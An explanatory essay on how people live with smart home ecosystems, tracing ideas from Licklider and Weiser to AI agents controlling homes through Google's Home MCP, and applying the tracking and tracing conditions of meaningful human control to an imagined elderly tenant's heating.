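# Living with Smart Ecosystems: Human Symbiosis and Meaningful Human Control

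## What human symbiosis with smart ecosystems means

A smart ecosystem is a set of devices, services and spaces that work together to sense people, draw conclusions about them and act around them, often without waiting for a command. A home whose thermostat, door lock and voice assistant share data is a small smart ecosystem; an airport or a whole city can be a large one. This description follows *Seven HCI Grand Challenges* (Stephanidis, Salvendy and colleagues, 2019), a survey of open problems by 32 researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies how people use computers. The paper calls the relationship between people and such systems a symbiosis, from the Greek for living together. Here it means a lasting close relationship in which people and technology affect each other, which may or may not benefit people.

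In an imagined but realistic example, an older man lives alone in a rented flat. His daughter helps from another city, mostly through her phone. The landlord owns the heating controller. A software assistant, which a company supplies and updates, runs the heating, the lights, the door lock and a sensor that detects falls. On an ordinary night, without any command from the tenant, the assistant may lower the heating, lock the door, light the way to the bathroom and classify a thump as a dropped book. *Grand challenges of smart technology for older adults* (Zhou, Salvendy and colleagues, 2025) draws on 13 experts to set out the problems that such technology raises for older people.

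### From disappearing computers to smart ecosystems

The idea predates smart devices. Weiser (1991) opened *The Computer for the 21st Century* with the claim that "The most profound technologies are those that disappear." His example was writing, which appears on street signs, billboards and even sweet wrappers. People read it without thinking of it as a technology. He wanted computers to become just as unnoticeable, and researchers came to call this programme ubiquitous computing.

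Weiser illustrated it with a day in the life of a designer named Sal. Farooq and Grudin (2016) revisited the story 25 years later in *Human-Computer Integration* and found that he "got a lot right", including electronic news and weather forecasts and a parking garage that directs Sal to a free space. Sal can also see digital trails of where her neighbours have walked, which they did not choose to share with her. Farooq and Grudin thought that Weiser's optimism led him to overlook what such trails mean for privacy and security.

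Ten years after Weiser, the IST Advisory Group, which advised the European Commission on information technology research, published a set of scenarios about daily life in 2010. It called its vision ambient intelligence, meaning surroundings that adapt to the people in them and offer services before anyone asks. According to Stephanidis and colleagues, the scenarios already addressed the goals and values that researchers are now discussing again.

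Something of Weiser's ideal survives in the 2019 article, which describes smart ecosystems twice in nearly the same words. In the running text, their parts cooperate "in a seamless and invisible manner"; in a table of definitions, "invisible" becomes "transparent". Engineers do use "transparent" that way, for a mechanism that nobody has to notice. But a page later the article calls for transparency in the opposite sense, so that people can see what a system decided and with what result. These two aims are in tension, because if the assistant in the flat is as unobtrusive as Weiser hoped, the tenant loses some of the cues that it has done anything at all.

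### Licklider's partnership

J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and engineer, brought the word symbiosis into computing. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) opens with the example of the fig tree and a small wasp. The wasp's larva lives in the fig's ovary and depends on it for food, and the tree cannot reproduce without the wasp, the only insect that pollinates it. Licklider wanted people and computers to form an equally close partnership that could think in ways no human brain ever had.

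Licklider distinguished symbiosis from two existing arrangements. In the older one, machines only extended the human arm or eye, and the operator supplied all the initiative and direction. In the newer one, engineers had tried to automate a job completely, failed, and left people to do what could not feasibly be automated. Licklider wrote that such operators are there more to help than to be helped. A smart-home tenant is in the second arrangement if he spends his mornings charging the fall sensor, dismissing its false alarms and restarting the lock after an update, because he is filling the gaps in someone else's automation.

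Licklider based his argument for human-computer symbiosis partly on a study of his own working day. In the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record what he did during the hours he regarded as work. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. At one point he needed to compare six experimental measurements of how well people understand speech against background noise. No two experimenters had defined the ratio of speech to noise in the same way, so he spent several hours making the figures comparable and then a few seconds seeing what they showed. He also noticed, with some embarrassment, that he chose what to attempt largely by how much clerical work it would take.

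Licklider based the 85 per cent figure on records he kept of his own activities. He admitted that the sampling was inadequate, and joked that his main activity turned out to be keeping records. The figure is best read as an illustration of where a computer might help a researcher, and it is not evidence about homes.

He derived a division of labour from the study. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, fix the criteria and judge the results. They would also handle the very improbable situations, whose combined probability, he warned, is often too large to neglect. Computers would do the routine work between decisions: searching, calculating, plotting, running simulations, and evaluating proposed actions in simple ways when there was enough data for statistical analysis.

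This scheme applies to the flat better than the time study does. The daughter's phone calls to find out whether the heating is on are clerical work in Licklider's sense, and a temperature sensor can replace them. Whether 19 degrees is warm enough for her father is an evaluation, which Licklider's scheme leaves to people. But Licklider pictured one expert working with a computer on his own problem. The flat has a tenant, a daughter and a landlord, who may each have a different criterion for a good temperature, and a supplier that chose the default. Leaving the goals to people therefore settles much less in the flat than in the case Licklider pictured in 1960, because it doesn't determine whose criterion applies.

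Licklider expected symbiosis to be temporary. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. He reckoned this left five years to develop symbiosis and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

### Software that acts when nobody is using it

For several decades after Licklider, a computer mostly waited for a person to feed in a deck of cards, type a command or click an icon, then responded and waited again. Farooq and Grudin argue that the most dramatic change since then was in what the computer does, unseen, while its user is doing something else. Programs began to run in the background on people's behalf, at first in small ways, such as a browser preparing the page its user was likely to open next. Farooq and Grudin call the resulting relationship human-computer integration, "a partnership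 or symbiotic relationship in which humans and software act with autonomy". Integration still includes interaction, and the two form a continuum. In 2016, they judged that software had moved far enough along this continuum to count as a partner.

"Living with Smart Ecosystems" uses two dinner examples to explain the difference between interaction and integration. In the first, a couple interacts with a hired cook by specifying the week's menu, and the cook prepares the meals and leaves. In the second, a husband is cooking and his wife wants burgers, but he has noticed vegetables close to their use-by date, so he suggests a stir-fry, asks her to chop, and lets her decide how spicy it should be. This is integration because each of them contributes something that the other did not know or had not asked for.

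A longer scenario follows a woman named Arya through a day with technology that existed when the paper was written. Her alarm goes off at 6:44, 16 minutes before the time she set, because bad weather will slow her drive to a meeting. Her car drives itself on the motorway until sunlight on the wet road hides the lane markings, then signals her to take over. Her son's tablet withholds a cartoon until he has finished an educational exercise. At lunch she notices advertisements in French, a language she does not understand. She works out that they began when she connected with some colleagues in France on social media, and wonders who told the advertisers.

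Farooq and Grudin write that computers are working on Arya's behalf throughout this scenario. Yet their table of examples lists the service that selects her advertisements under integration, next to the alarm. The alarm serves Arya, while the advertising service earns money from her attention and annoys her. Both fit the definition because the software acts autonomously and affects what she does next, so the definition cannot separate help from exploitation. The dinner analogy hides this problem because a husband eats the stir-fry too, whereas the assistant in the flat has no such stake in the result. It serves the aims its supplier and its owners have built into it, which may differ from the tenant's.

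Other researchers reject the idea of a partner. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) traces the disagreement to the 1960s. Licklider wanted a computer that people could think with as they would with a colleague. The engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed in 1962 to augment the human intellect with a system of tools, methods and training that stayed under human direction. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has recently taken Engelbart's side. He asks designers to describe software as a powerful tool or appliance rather than an intelligent teammate, because he thinks talk of teammates blurs who is responsible. Tong also finds that writers now use "symbiotic" and "augmented" so loosely that some treat them as synonyms and others warn against confusing them.

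Tong probably draws the line between the founders too sharply. The review calls Licklider's partnership co-equal, but Licklider had people set the goals and criteria and make the final judgement, and wrote that in diagnosis and pattern-matching the computer would have "a clearly secondary status". Describing a smart home as a symbiosis therefore need not imply that its heating controller is an equal partner. Shneiderman's worry about responsibility still applies to smart homes, perhaps more than to offices, because much of the software there acts when no one is watching. Lopes (2025), who argues for integration in the talk *What if the “I” in HCI stands for Integration?*, still counts keeping users in control and avoiding dependence on devices among the open problems.

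### Who gains

The fig and the wasp both gain, and that example has led people to associate symbiosis with mutual benefit ever since. Biologists use the word more broadly. *Human Computer Symbiosis* (Eluyefa, 2016) notes that the biological term covers mutualism, commensalism and parasitism, whether the association is beneficial, harmful or neutral. Yet the same paper opens by defining symbiosis as mutual benefit, which shows how easily people fall back on the narrower, positive meaning.

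In mutualism both sides gain. Suppose the tenant falls in the kitchen, the sensor detects it, and his daughter gets a neighbour to the door within ten minutes. Suppose he also flags false alarms, and the supplier uses those corrections to improve the detector. The tenant is safer, and the supplier has a better product to sell.

Commensalism benefits one side without harming the other. The supplier might use temperature readings from thousands of flats to design a better boiler, while this tenant's rooms stay as warm as before. Clear cases are harder to find than this example suggests. If the readings also reveal when he is away, he bears a risk, and the arrangement is commensal only as long as nobody misuses the readings.

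In parasitism, one side gains from something that harms the other. If the rent includes heating, the landlord can save fuel by setting the controller to leave the tenant cold at night. The supplier might also sell the tenant's door-lock records to an insurer, which then raises the tenant's premium. In both cases the system is working as someone configured it to.

Applying these terms to a home takes some care. First, a controller has no interests, so "the other side" is always a person or firm, such as the supplier, the landlord or the daughter. Second, biologists can compare gains and losses by their effect on survival and reproduction, but a household has no such common measure. The sensor that reassures the daughter may make her father feel watched, and whether the two of them are better off depends on how much weight each consideration gets and who decides. One flat can also contain all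 three forms at once, with a helpful fall sensor on the same network as an exploitative lock, and a relationship can shift from one form to another as the tenant's habits and skills change. So when a company or a researcher calls a home symbiotic, the listener can tell that people and systems affect each other there, but not whether anybody benefits.

### What the 2019 group asked for

Stephanidis and colleagues define human-technology symbiosis in terms of how people will live and work "harmoniously together with technology". The word "harmoniously" implies a benefit, whereas the biological term also covers parasitism. Their main claim, that symbiosis calls for meaningful human control, transparency and accountability, is a serious proposal if read as a claim about what makes such a relationship worth having. It would be false if read literally, since a tenant with no control over his flat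 would still be living in symbiosis with it.

"Living with Smart Ecosystems" argues that people should keep supervising a system however good its inferences are, much as an airline pilot sets high-level goals and monitors the flight systems without handling the controls minute by minute. Any form of supervision rests on the principle that people, and not computers and their algorithms, should ultimately remain in control of what autonomous systems do, and thus be morally responsible for it. Philosophers have developed this principle into two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking concerns the reasons a system responds to, and tracing concerns the people who can answer for it. Supervision requires information, and therefore transparency about decisions and outcomes. It also requires accountability, which the article, borrowing from earlier work on the ethics of AI, defines as an answer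 to the question "who is responsible for the way it works?"

Two properties of learning systems, opacity and unpredictability, stand in the way. A system that keeps learning from data can change in ways that are not explicit even to its developers, and it can then behave in ways that no one predicted. The group first proposes that designers tell users plainly that a system is unpredictable, so that surprises do not destroy their trust. It then goes much further, suggesting that one could argue for prohibiting opaque and unpredictable behaviour in safety-critical situations. In the flat, that might rule out a fall sensor that keeps rewriting its own criteria but still allow the hallway lights to keep adapting.

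Much of this is persuasive without any data. The tenant cannot correct a heating schedule that he does not know exists, and knowing about it will not help him if the landlord and the supplier each refer him to the other. "Living with Smart Ecosystems" also concedes that a visible system may still be incomprehensible, and that disclosure may have no effect or may expose private information. The comparison with pilots is weaker. Pilots train for years and monitor their instruments while on duty, whereas the tenant has had no training and is asleep for a third of the day. Supervision that works for pilots may therefore not work for tenants, and the article does not test it in real homes.

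Early in 2018 the organisers emailed each member of the group, asking them to name and describe, independently, the five challenges most important to their area. The organisers sorted the answers, at most 160, into ten categories. The group debated these on 20 July 2018 at a one-day meeting during the HCI International conference in Las Vegas. Further consolidation produced seven challenges, including human-technology symbiosis, listed in no order of importance. The published account does not show how many members named each challenge or how much they disagreed before the meeting.

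This is the judgement of experts who have spent careers on the subject, and it deserves respect, but nobody sampled users or counted harms. A different invitation list might well have produced a different seven. All 32 experts belonged to the community around one conference series. Most worked at universities; others were at Google, IBM, Intel, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, and two were at research bodies of the US Army. None of their affiliations is with an organisation of tenants, patients or older people.

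Six years later, a smaller group revisited the list in *Seven HCI grand challenges revisited* (Stephanidis, Salvendy and colleagues, 2025). They kept the seven headings but replaced the poll of members with an analysis of the research literature. They found that AI now affects all seven areas, and they shifted their emphasis towards making AI more transparent, aligning it with human values, and developing technologies that explain themselves and protect privacy, to strengthen users' trust and control. The literature analysis gives the revisit a broader base than one day's debate, though it still depends on the group's judgement about what to read and how to weigh it. Ten of the twelve authors had also co-written the 2019 article, so their agreement with it offers little independent support.

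## How a smart ecosystem senses, decides and acts

When a tenant gets up at 3 a.m. to go to the bathroom, the hall light comes on dimly, the heating stays low and the front door stays locked, all without him asking. *Research and Education Towards Smart and Sustainable World* (Riekki and Mämmelä, 2021), which proposes a direction for research on such systems, describes how they work as a feedback loop. Sensors measure the surroundings, a decision block picks an action, and actuators (the parts that switch or move something) carry it out, which changes what the sensors measure next. A system that also learns changes its behaviour based on earlier results. The decision block does two jobs, working out what is happening and choosing what to do about it, and these fail in different ways. Counting them separately gives five steps: sensing, inferring, choosing, acting and learning.

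### From a footstep to a lit hallway

Sensing turns a physical change into a reading. When the tenant's body heat crosses a motion detector's view, the detector sends a reading such as "hall, motion, 03:04". The device maker controls this step through the detector's software, and whoever mounted the detector controls what it covers. A detector with a flat battery sends no reading, and one whose clock has drifted sends the wrong time, which matters to any rule that applies only at night. Commercial products have such faults. Google's list of changes for 11 November 2026, which GoogleWatchBlog's *Google Home* (2026) reprints in German, includes more accurate clocks and fewer unexpected restarts for older Nest cameras.

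A sensor also measures conditions where it is installed, which may not be where the person is. The landlord's thermostat reads the temperature in the hall while the tenant sleeps in a colder room. Google's fourth-generation Nest Learning Thermostat can partly address this by using other makers' room sensors to even out hot and cold spots.

Inferring turns the readings into a description of the situation, such as that the tenant is up and walking, probably to the bathroom. A hub in the flat can manage simple cases, but video and sound are often interpreted on a company's servers. Google's *Empowering service providers and hardware partners with Gemini for Home* describes how Gemini, the company's family of AI models, reduces hours of sensor and video data to a daily summary, which might report that "Julie delivered flowers to Marina upstairs". A camera records only moving shapes. The model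 infers who the visitor was, what she was doing and for whom, and the summary doesn't indicate how likely each inference is to be correct.

When owners describe a camera event that should trigger an automation, Google advises them to mention only what the camera can clearly see and to refer to people as "person" or "someone", according to tips reprinted by Droid Life (2026). Under that advice, an owner could write "Someone is on the floor" but not "Someone looks unwell".

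Rare events make inference even harder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the flat produces ten harmless thumps a day and the tenant falls once a year. The fall sensor detects 95 per cent of falls and wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless thumps. In a year it will raise about 73 false alarms and probably one true one. Although the sensor's accuracy figures sound good, only a little over 1 per cent of its alarms will be real falls. If the supplier raises the threshold to reduce false alarms, the sensor will miss more falls.

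Choosing combines the description with a goal and a list of permitted actions to produce a command such as "hall light, 20 per cent". The platform, the software that connects devices from different makers, usually does this, using settings that the supplier, the landlord and the daughter may each have entered. Riekki and Mämmelä adopt an engineering definition of intelligence in which the ultimate goal and the criteria of success come from outside the system. A correct inference can therefore lead to a bad action, as it would under the landlord's fuel-saving setting.

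In the acting step, a device turns the command into light, heat or a moving bolt, then reports its new state. The command may travel from the platform's servers to the lamp maker's servers and back to the flat through the router, and it can be lost at several points along the way. A failure is worse when it goes unreported, because nobody knows to try again. ID.nl's *Gemini in Google Home wordt slimmer* describes a fault, since fixed, in which Gemini sometimes failed to set a sleep timer when asked, so the music people fell asleep to could keep playing. In the flat, a switch may report "on" although the bulb has blown.

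In the learning step, the system uses the result to change a threshold, schedule or model. Software in the flat can adjust to one household within days, while a company pools evidence from many homes and sends out updates more slowly. Google, for example, offers device makers a diagnostic service that matches users' complaints against logs of the commands that ran and the states of the devices. This depends on somebody noticing a problem and complaining. If the tenant finds the hall light too bright at 3 a.m., he probably won't open an app to report it, and the software may treat his silence as approval.

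Mistakes from earlier steps can also become training data. If the sensor labels a fall as a dropped book and nobody corrects it, the supplier's next model may learn from the wrong label. Riekki and Mämmelä list flawed learned behaviour, failed parts, contradictory sensor data and unclear goals as reasons why people must be able to step in.

### Rules, learned models and agents

Household systems differ most in how they choose, and a request as vague as "make it comfortable" brings the differences out.

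An example of a fixed if-then rule is "if there is motion in the hall between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m., set the hall light to 20 per cent". A person wrote it, anyone with access can read it, and it does the same thing every night, no matter who is in the hall. A system of such rules can respond to "make it comfortable" only if someone has already linked those words to a list of settings, such as 21 degrees and the lamps at 40 per cent. It then applies the same settings in January as in a July heatwave.

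A learned model replaces the rule with a prediction. The software records what the tenant does, along with the hour, the season and the temperature, and picks the setting he would most probably have picked. It may start warming the living room before he asks. If he asks for comfort, it sets his usual temperature for a winter evening, perhaps 19 degrees.

The model's weak point is the record of past settings it learns from. If the landlord has capped the heating at 19 degrees, the tenant has never chosen more than 19, and the model cannot distinguish the temperature he prefers from the highest one available. The system may also record adjustments his daughter makes by phone as his. When he comes home from hospital wanting warmer rooms, the model will keep predicting his earlier habits until it has data from enough new evenings.

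An AI agent is software, now usually built around a language model, that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Starting from a person's words, it can look up what the flat contains, check the temperature and whether a window is open, search the history of earlier evenings, and then plan to close the blind, raise the bedroom to 20 degrees and dim the lamps. Tom's Guide's *Google just made a huge smart home move* contrasts a fixed bedtime routine, which locks the doors, adjusts the thermostat and turns off the lights whatever the state of the house, with an agent that could first check what needed doing.

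That flexibility allows errors that a fixed rule cannot make. The agent may interpret "comfortable" as quiet and turn off the radio the tenant likes to fall asleep to, and the same words may produce a different plan tomorrow. Smaller misreadings already occur. When a request matched several bedrooms, Gemini could turn on the light in the wrong one. Since the November update it should ask which room the person means, though ID.nl reports that Google gave no figures for the improvement. Infobae's *Google mejora la velocidad y fluidez de Gemini para el Hogar* (2026) reports that two weeks later Google fixed a fault in which Gemini sometimes lost the thread of a follow-up such as "turn them on again".

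The simple rule is probably the best of the three for the 3 a.m. walk to the bathroom, because the situation recurs, the goal is clear, and the tenant gains nothing from having it interpreted afresh each time. The agent is more likely than the other two to respond well to "make it comfortable" on an evening when he has guests and a cold.

In practice, systems combine these methods. Since November, outside agents have been able to create and change automations in Google Home as well as operate devices. In ID.nl's example, a user asks an agent to dim the lights every evening, and the agent writes a rule to do so. The agent interprets the request once, and the resulting rule runs every evening, even if nobody remembers the request. According to GoogleWatchBlog, agents cannot permanently delete automations, but the owner can delete one in the app or ask an agent to disable it.

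### Commands that nobody meant to give

Implicit input is behaviour that a system acts on although the person did not mean it as an instruction. When the tenant got up at 3 a.m., for example, the system treated his movement as a command. Location can also serve as input, as can posture, such as sitting up in bed or lying on the kitchen floor. Habit can too, as when the boiler starts at six because the tenant has got up at half past six all winter.

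Companies sell this as a convenience. In *How smart home is becoming interface between AI agents and physical world*, Shivam reports that Amazon says its assistant Alexa+ can take account of the time of day, the location inside the home and established habits, and that Samsung's appliances can adjust to sleep patterns.

When the tenant presses a light switch, he knows that he has given an instruction, so he notices if the wrong lamp comes on. He can also see from the switch that there is something to operate, and roughly how. A motion detector gives little sign of what it can do, and a sensor inside a thermostat gives even less. He cannot tell which of his movements the system treats as input, and he cannot easily avoid giving it. One walk to the bathroom may turn on a light, shift the heating schedule and appear in a summary that his daughter reads. A visiting nurse's movements also become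 input, though she never chose the system.

The harm a misreading can do depends on the action it triggers, and unlocking a front door is a serious one. With a digital key in Google's Wallet app, Android users can unlock a compatible front door with a tap or, hands-free, by approaching it. In hands-free use, walking up to the door counts as a request to unlock it. That is usually what the person wants, but designers have to handle exceptions, such as a resident who goes to the door to see who is knocking.

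### What household platforms allow in late 2026

Google opened its platform to other companies' agents on 16 September 2026 through Home MCP. Home MCP uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic created for connecting AI models to outside data and tools. Mynavi News' *Google「Home MCP」早期提供開始、ClaudeなどAIエージェントからGoogle Homeを操作・分析* (2026) lists the five operations available at launch: retrieve the layout of a home, list its devices, read their current states, operate them, and search past states and events. An outside agent therefore receives Google's sensing results, does much of the inferring and choosing itself, and sends its commands through Google.

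Constantin (2026), in *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents*, describes what early testers built with this access. An agent can summarise footage from several cameras, count the loads of laundry in a week, or find clips that show a parent what the children did when they got home. The November update gave agents access to more functions of devices such as thermostats, kitchen appliances, car chargers and smoke alarms.

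Few tenants will use Home MCP soon. At launch it required a $20-a-month US subscription, and the user had to create a project on Google's cloud service and register credentials for the agent. In the flat, the daughter would be the more likely person to set this up, and the agent would then work under permissions she had granted.

Google caps the rate of requests, blocks sensitive actions such as unlocking doors, and lets the owner withdraw an agent's access at any time, according to Mynavi News. The block on security-related actions was still in place after the November update. Google also warns in its developer documentation, quoted by Constantin, that connecting an agent "can result in unexpected or even undesired behaviour".

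The block on unlocking is sensible, since an agent that misreads a request could otherwise open the flat to a stranger. But if the tenant falls, the agent cannot open the door for the neighbour, and a person with a key has to do it. The block restricts only the acting step. An agent that cannot unlock the door may still be able to look up when somebody locked it, when the lights went out and whether anything has moved since, which is much of the information a burglar would want.

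Unlike Google, Amazon makes its own Alexa+ the main agent through which people reach their devices and Amazon's services, according to Shivam. If a user says a room is too hot, Alexa+ turns on the air conditioner. Samsung spreads the work across its appliances, its assistant Bixby and SmartThings, the platform that links them. Samsung says SmartThings can learn habits and automate tasks. Shivam reports the companies' claims without testing them and lists no actions that Amazon or Samsung blocks, so his comparison is more useful for understanding their strategies than their safeguards.

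He also contrasts Google, which sets the limits itself, with Home Assistant, an open-source platform where he says users choose device by device what an AI agent can reach. This is only partly right, because according to Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol*, the main connection gives an agent every set of tools by default, including one that can read all devices, logs and history and perform any action. Connecting this way requires an administrator's account. The device-by-device list governs a narrower set of tools, and the read-only option is off by default. Households that connected an agent before the all-tools option existed keep their earlier selection, which may be what Shivam had in mind. A household that accepts today's defaults gives an agent more power than Google does, including, as the documentation is worded, the power to unlock a connected door.

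According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*, an owner who moves a home from the older Google Assistant to Gemini cannot switch back, and compatible devices added later will also use Gemini. If the landlord or the daughter administers the account, the tenant can lose an assistant whose quirks he has learned, with no say in the change.

### The same steps at a road junction

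Traffic signals that adapt to demand follow the same five steps in a public setting. Wire loops under the road detect the metal of vehicles above them, and a computer uses their readings to estimate the queue on each approach. It then lengthens one green light by a few seconds and shortens another. The lights change, and the next counts show whether the queue has shrunk. The city's traffic department sets the goal, typically less delay, and a contractor may maintain the equipment. A driver's arrival is implicit input, like the tenant's footsteps, and many drivers don't know the loops exist.

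A city has hundreds of such junctions, and no single computer should run them all in detail. Riekki and Mämmelä favour hierarchies of fairly independent subsystems here. Adaptive signals often follow that pattern, with a central computer coordinating neighbouring junctions and each junction falling back on its own timings if it loses contact. A separate safety circuit at the junction monitors the lamps and shuts down normal operation if conflicting greens appear. Like Google's block on unlocking doors, it works regardless of how the software arrived at the command.

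Errors occur here as they do in the flat. A car that breaks down over a loop registers as a queue that never clears. The loop may not detect a bicycle with little metal in it, so the cyclist waits for a green light that does not come. The cyclist is also missing from the counts that engineers later use to retune the signals.

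## What makes human control meaningful

Nobody operates the flat or the road junction from minute to minute. People chose the goals, fitted the sensors and can change the settings, but most of them are asleep while the systems run overnight. Whether this still counts as human control was already a pressing question in the debate on weapons before anyone asked it about heating systems.

### A phrase from the weapons debate

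Article 36, a British group that campaigns to reduce the harm weapons do to civilians, introduced the term "meaningful human control" to the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. Once launched, these weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) list three objections critics had raised. Robots may be unable to tell soldiers from civilians or to judge whether an attack is proportionate. Putting a machine in charge of life and death may be wrong however well it performs. And after an unlawful killing, it may be impossible to hold anybody responsible. A principle requiring people to stay in control, and so stay responsible, addressed all three objections, which probably helped it win wide support.

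Supporters of "meaningful human control" disagreed about what it required. Some thought that NATO's existing procedures for choosing targets and weapons were enough, if officers followed them properly. Others insisted that an operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that engineers and legislators could not derive rules from a principle whose meaning was unsettled.

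Governments have not settled what makes human control meaningful either. At a UN weapons conference in Geneva in November 2026, states agreed to spend two more years working on a possible accord but did not commit to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). A group of government experts will draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, Anews reports.

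A person can take part in a system's decision, and even be the last one who could have prevented it, yet have little real influence over it. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* explains why having a military operator "in the kill chain" is too loose a test of human control. The operator sees only what the system shows, has little time, and tends to accept what it proposes. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* adds that some systems work at a pace and scale far beyond what a person can supervise.

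### A theory of responsibility, extended to machines

To explain what was missing, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned to the philosophy of free will, where people have long argued about how much control someone needs over an action to be responsible for it. Libertarians about free will think responsibility requires a power to choose that is free from the influence of genes, brain and circumstances. Sceptics doubt that anybody has such a power and conclude that nobody is ever responsible. Compatibilists think people can be responsible for actions with ordinary causes, provided those causes work in the right way.

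If responsibility depended on a special power that only humans have, handing a decision to a device might remove responsibility altogether. A compatibilist can instead ask what the process that led to the action was sensitive to, even if part of that process ran through a device. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take no side in the general debate over compatibilism, but they build on a compatibilist theory that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998.

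Fischer and Ravizza say that a responsible person has "guidance control" over an action. The first of its two conditions is that the mechanism that produced the action, meaning the actual process of deciding, must be moderately responsive to reasons. Across a wide enough range of circumstances, this process must enable the person to recognise a strong reason to act, or not to act, and lead them to follow it. For example, a woman with agoraphobia could rescue a stranger in the street without serious risk. She agrees that she ought to go, but her phobia keeps her indoors. Her own mind causes her to stay inside, but through a process that does not respond to the reason she recognises.

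The mechanism must also be the person's own, which excludes decisions that come from brainwashing or manipulation. People make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. To do this, they must believe, on appropriate evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for those effects. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has taken responsibility for a random mechanism and cannot blame the coin for the result.

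Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then treat a machine as part of the mechanism through which people act. They support this with the view from cognitive science that thinking can extend beyond the brain into tools and surroundings. On this account, a landlord who programs a night schedule acts through the heating controller at 3 a.m. while he is asleep. Responsiveness to reasons becomes the tracking condition, and ownership the tracing condition.

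Fischer and Ravizza's account fits a controller less closely than a mind, because it concerns one person's decisions, while the controller combines the landlord's settings, the supplier's software and perhaps a record of the tenant's habits. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recognize this difficulty and say that tracing in particular has to cover several people and intelligent subsystems.

### Tracking

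A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour varies with the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The term "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain with a tennis match. A viewer watching Federer play Nadal in the Wimbledon final goes to make coffee when Federer is close to winning. She comes back, sees him serving at match point, switches off the television and concludes that he is champion. But rain had stopped play, and the BBC was showing the previous year's final, in which Federer also beat Nadal. Play later resumes and Federer wins. Her belief is true and she has good grounds for it, but she does not know that he has won.

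Nozick's diagnosis is that she would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost. For a person S to know a fact P, P must be true and S must believe it, and two further conditions must hold:

- if P were false, S would not believe P;
- if P were true, S would believe P, even if other circumstances were somewhat different.

For a machine, the test has two parts. The system must represent the relevant facts correctly, such as whether children are near a target. It must also respond to people's moral reasons for acting or holding back, and change its behaviour if those reasons change. Both parts concern what the system would do in other circumstances, so a good record does not prove that it tracks anything relevant. For example, one image classifier separated wolves from huskies by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky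 in the snow a wolf.

Suppose the landlord's fuel-saving setting lets the flat cool to 15 degrees between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. One night in January, the tenant is in bed with pneumonia. The controller has only a clock and a thermostat in the hall, and neither responds to illness, so the temperature falls as usual. The heating tracks the landlord's wish to save fuel but fails to track the tenant's need for warmth. It had the same defect on earlier nights, but nobody would have found it by looking at how those nights went, because the tenant was well and slept soundly.

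Tracking is a matter of degree. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that probabilistic systems can meet the tracking condition, and accept that somebody has to set a reasonable threshold for a given purpose. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* likewise describes control as stronger when a system responds better to its controllers' reasons. It contrasts this with older engineering theories, which measured control by how directly a person operated the machine.

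### Tracing

Tracing starts from cases where the person closest to the harm was in no state to control it. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving well when he causes a crash, but he is responsible because he chose to drink knowing he would drive. If someone had secretly drugged his tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

Aircraft pilots normally defer to a collision avoidance system in split-second emergencies, although they can override it. A pilot is supposed to check beforehand, or have others check, that the system will let him do what he ought to do. If he skips the check and is later locked into a manoeuvre that causes a crash, he can be responsible for the omission. But he also relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them failed in their duty, responsibility may trace back to that person. Designers must also make such checks possible.

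Under the full condition, at least one person who designs, programs, operates or deploys the system must understand its capabilities and possible effects. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately blame him or her for those effects. Being "in the position to" understand is enough in both cases, so a supplier cannot avoid blame by choosing not to find out.

The landlord may well meet this condition. He chose 15 degrees, he can easily learn what cold does to an old man with pneumonia, and he should expect the tenant's daughter to be angry. If so, the heating that night satisfies tracing, because someone can answer for it, but fails tracking, because it did not respond to the reason that mattered. A learned model might instead satisfy tracking and fail tracing, if it kept the sick man warm by picking up some pattern in his movements but nobody at the supplier could understand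 how it did so or when it would stop.

### A button and a valve

These two conditions help explain why a person pressing a button may not have meaningful control. Suppose the supplier wants a human involved, so each evening its app prompts the daughter to approve the night setting. Her phone shows "Start saving mode?" with no temperature and no mention of her father's cough. She taps yes, as she has on the previous 40 evenings. She would have tapped yes whether he was ill or well, so her approval adds nothing to tracking. She does not know how far the temperature will fall and could not have learned this from the screen, so responsibility cannot properly be traced to her either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use a borrowed phrase to describe this kind of control, "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on".

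Nobody supervises a valve that shuts off the gas to a cooker when a detector finds a leak. It should close when gas builds up and stay open otherwise, whether the kitchen is hot, damp or full of steam. An engineer chose the threshold knowing that a late closure could kill the tenant and a needless one could leave him without a hot meal. She tested the valve under those conditions and signed the results, and the supplier can name her. If the tests were good, the valve responds to the reasons that matter and somebody can answer for it, even though no one approves each closure.

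That is a big "if", and most of the argument depends on it. Tracking, by definition, requires a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive, so a supplier who removes the button has to provide evidence of this instead. A supplier can do that for a valve with one job, but the evidence is much harder to get for an assistant that manages a whole home.

### Four properties on a cold night

The tracking and tracing conditions give designers goals but little guidance on how to meet them. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) try to fill this gap with four properties for systems in which people and AI work together. The 13 researchers, all based in Delft and including van den Hoven, brainstormed ways to meet the two conditions and sorted their ideas into themes. They illustrate the properties with automated cars and software that scores job applicants'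 video interviews. The heating case tests the properties in a setting the researchers did not choose.

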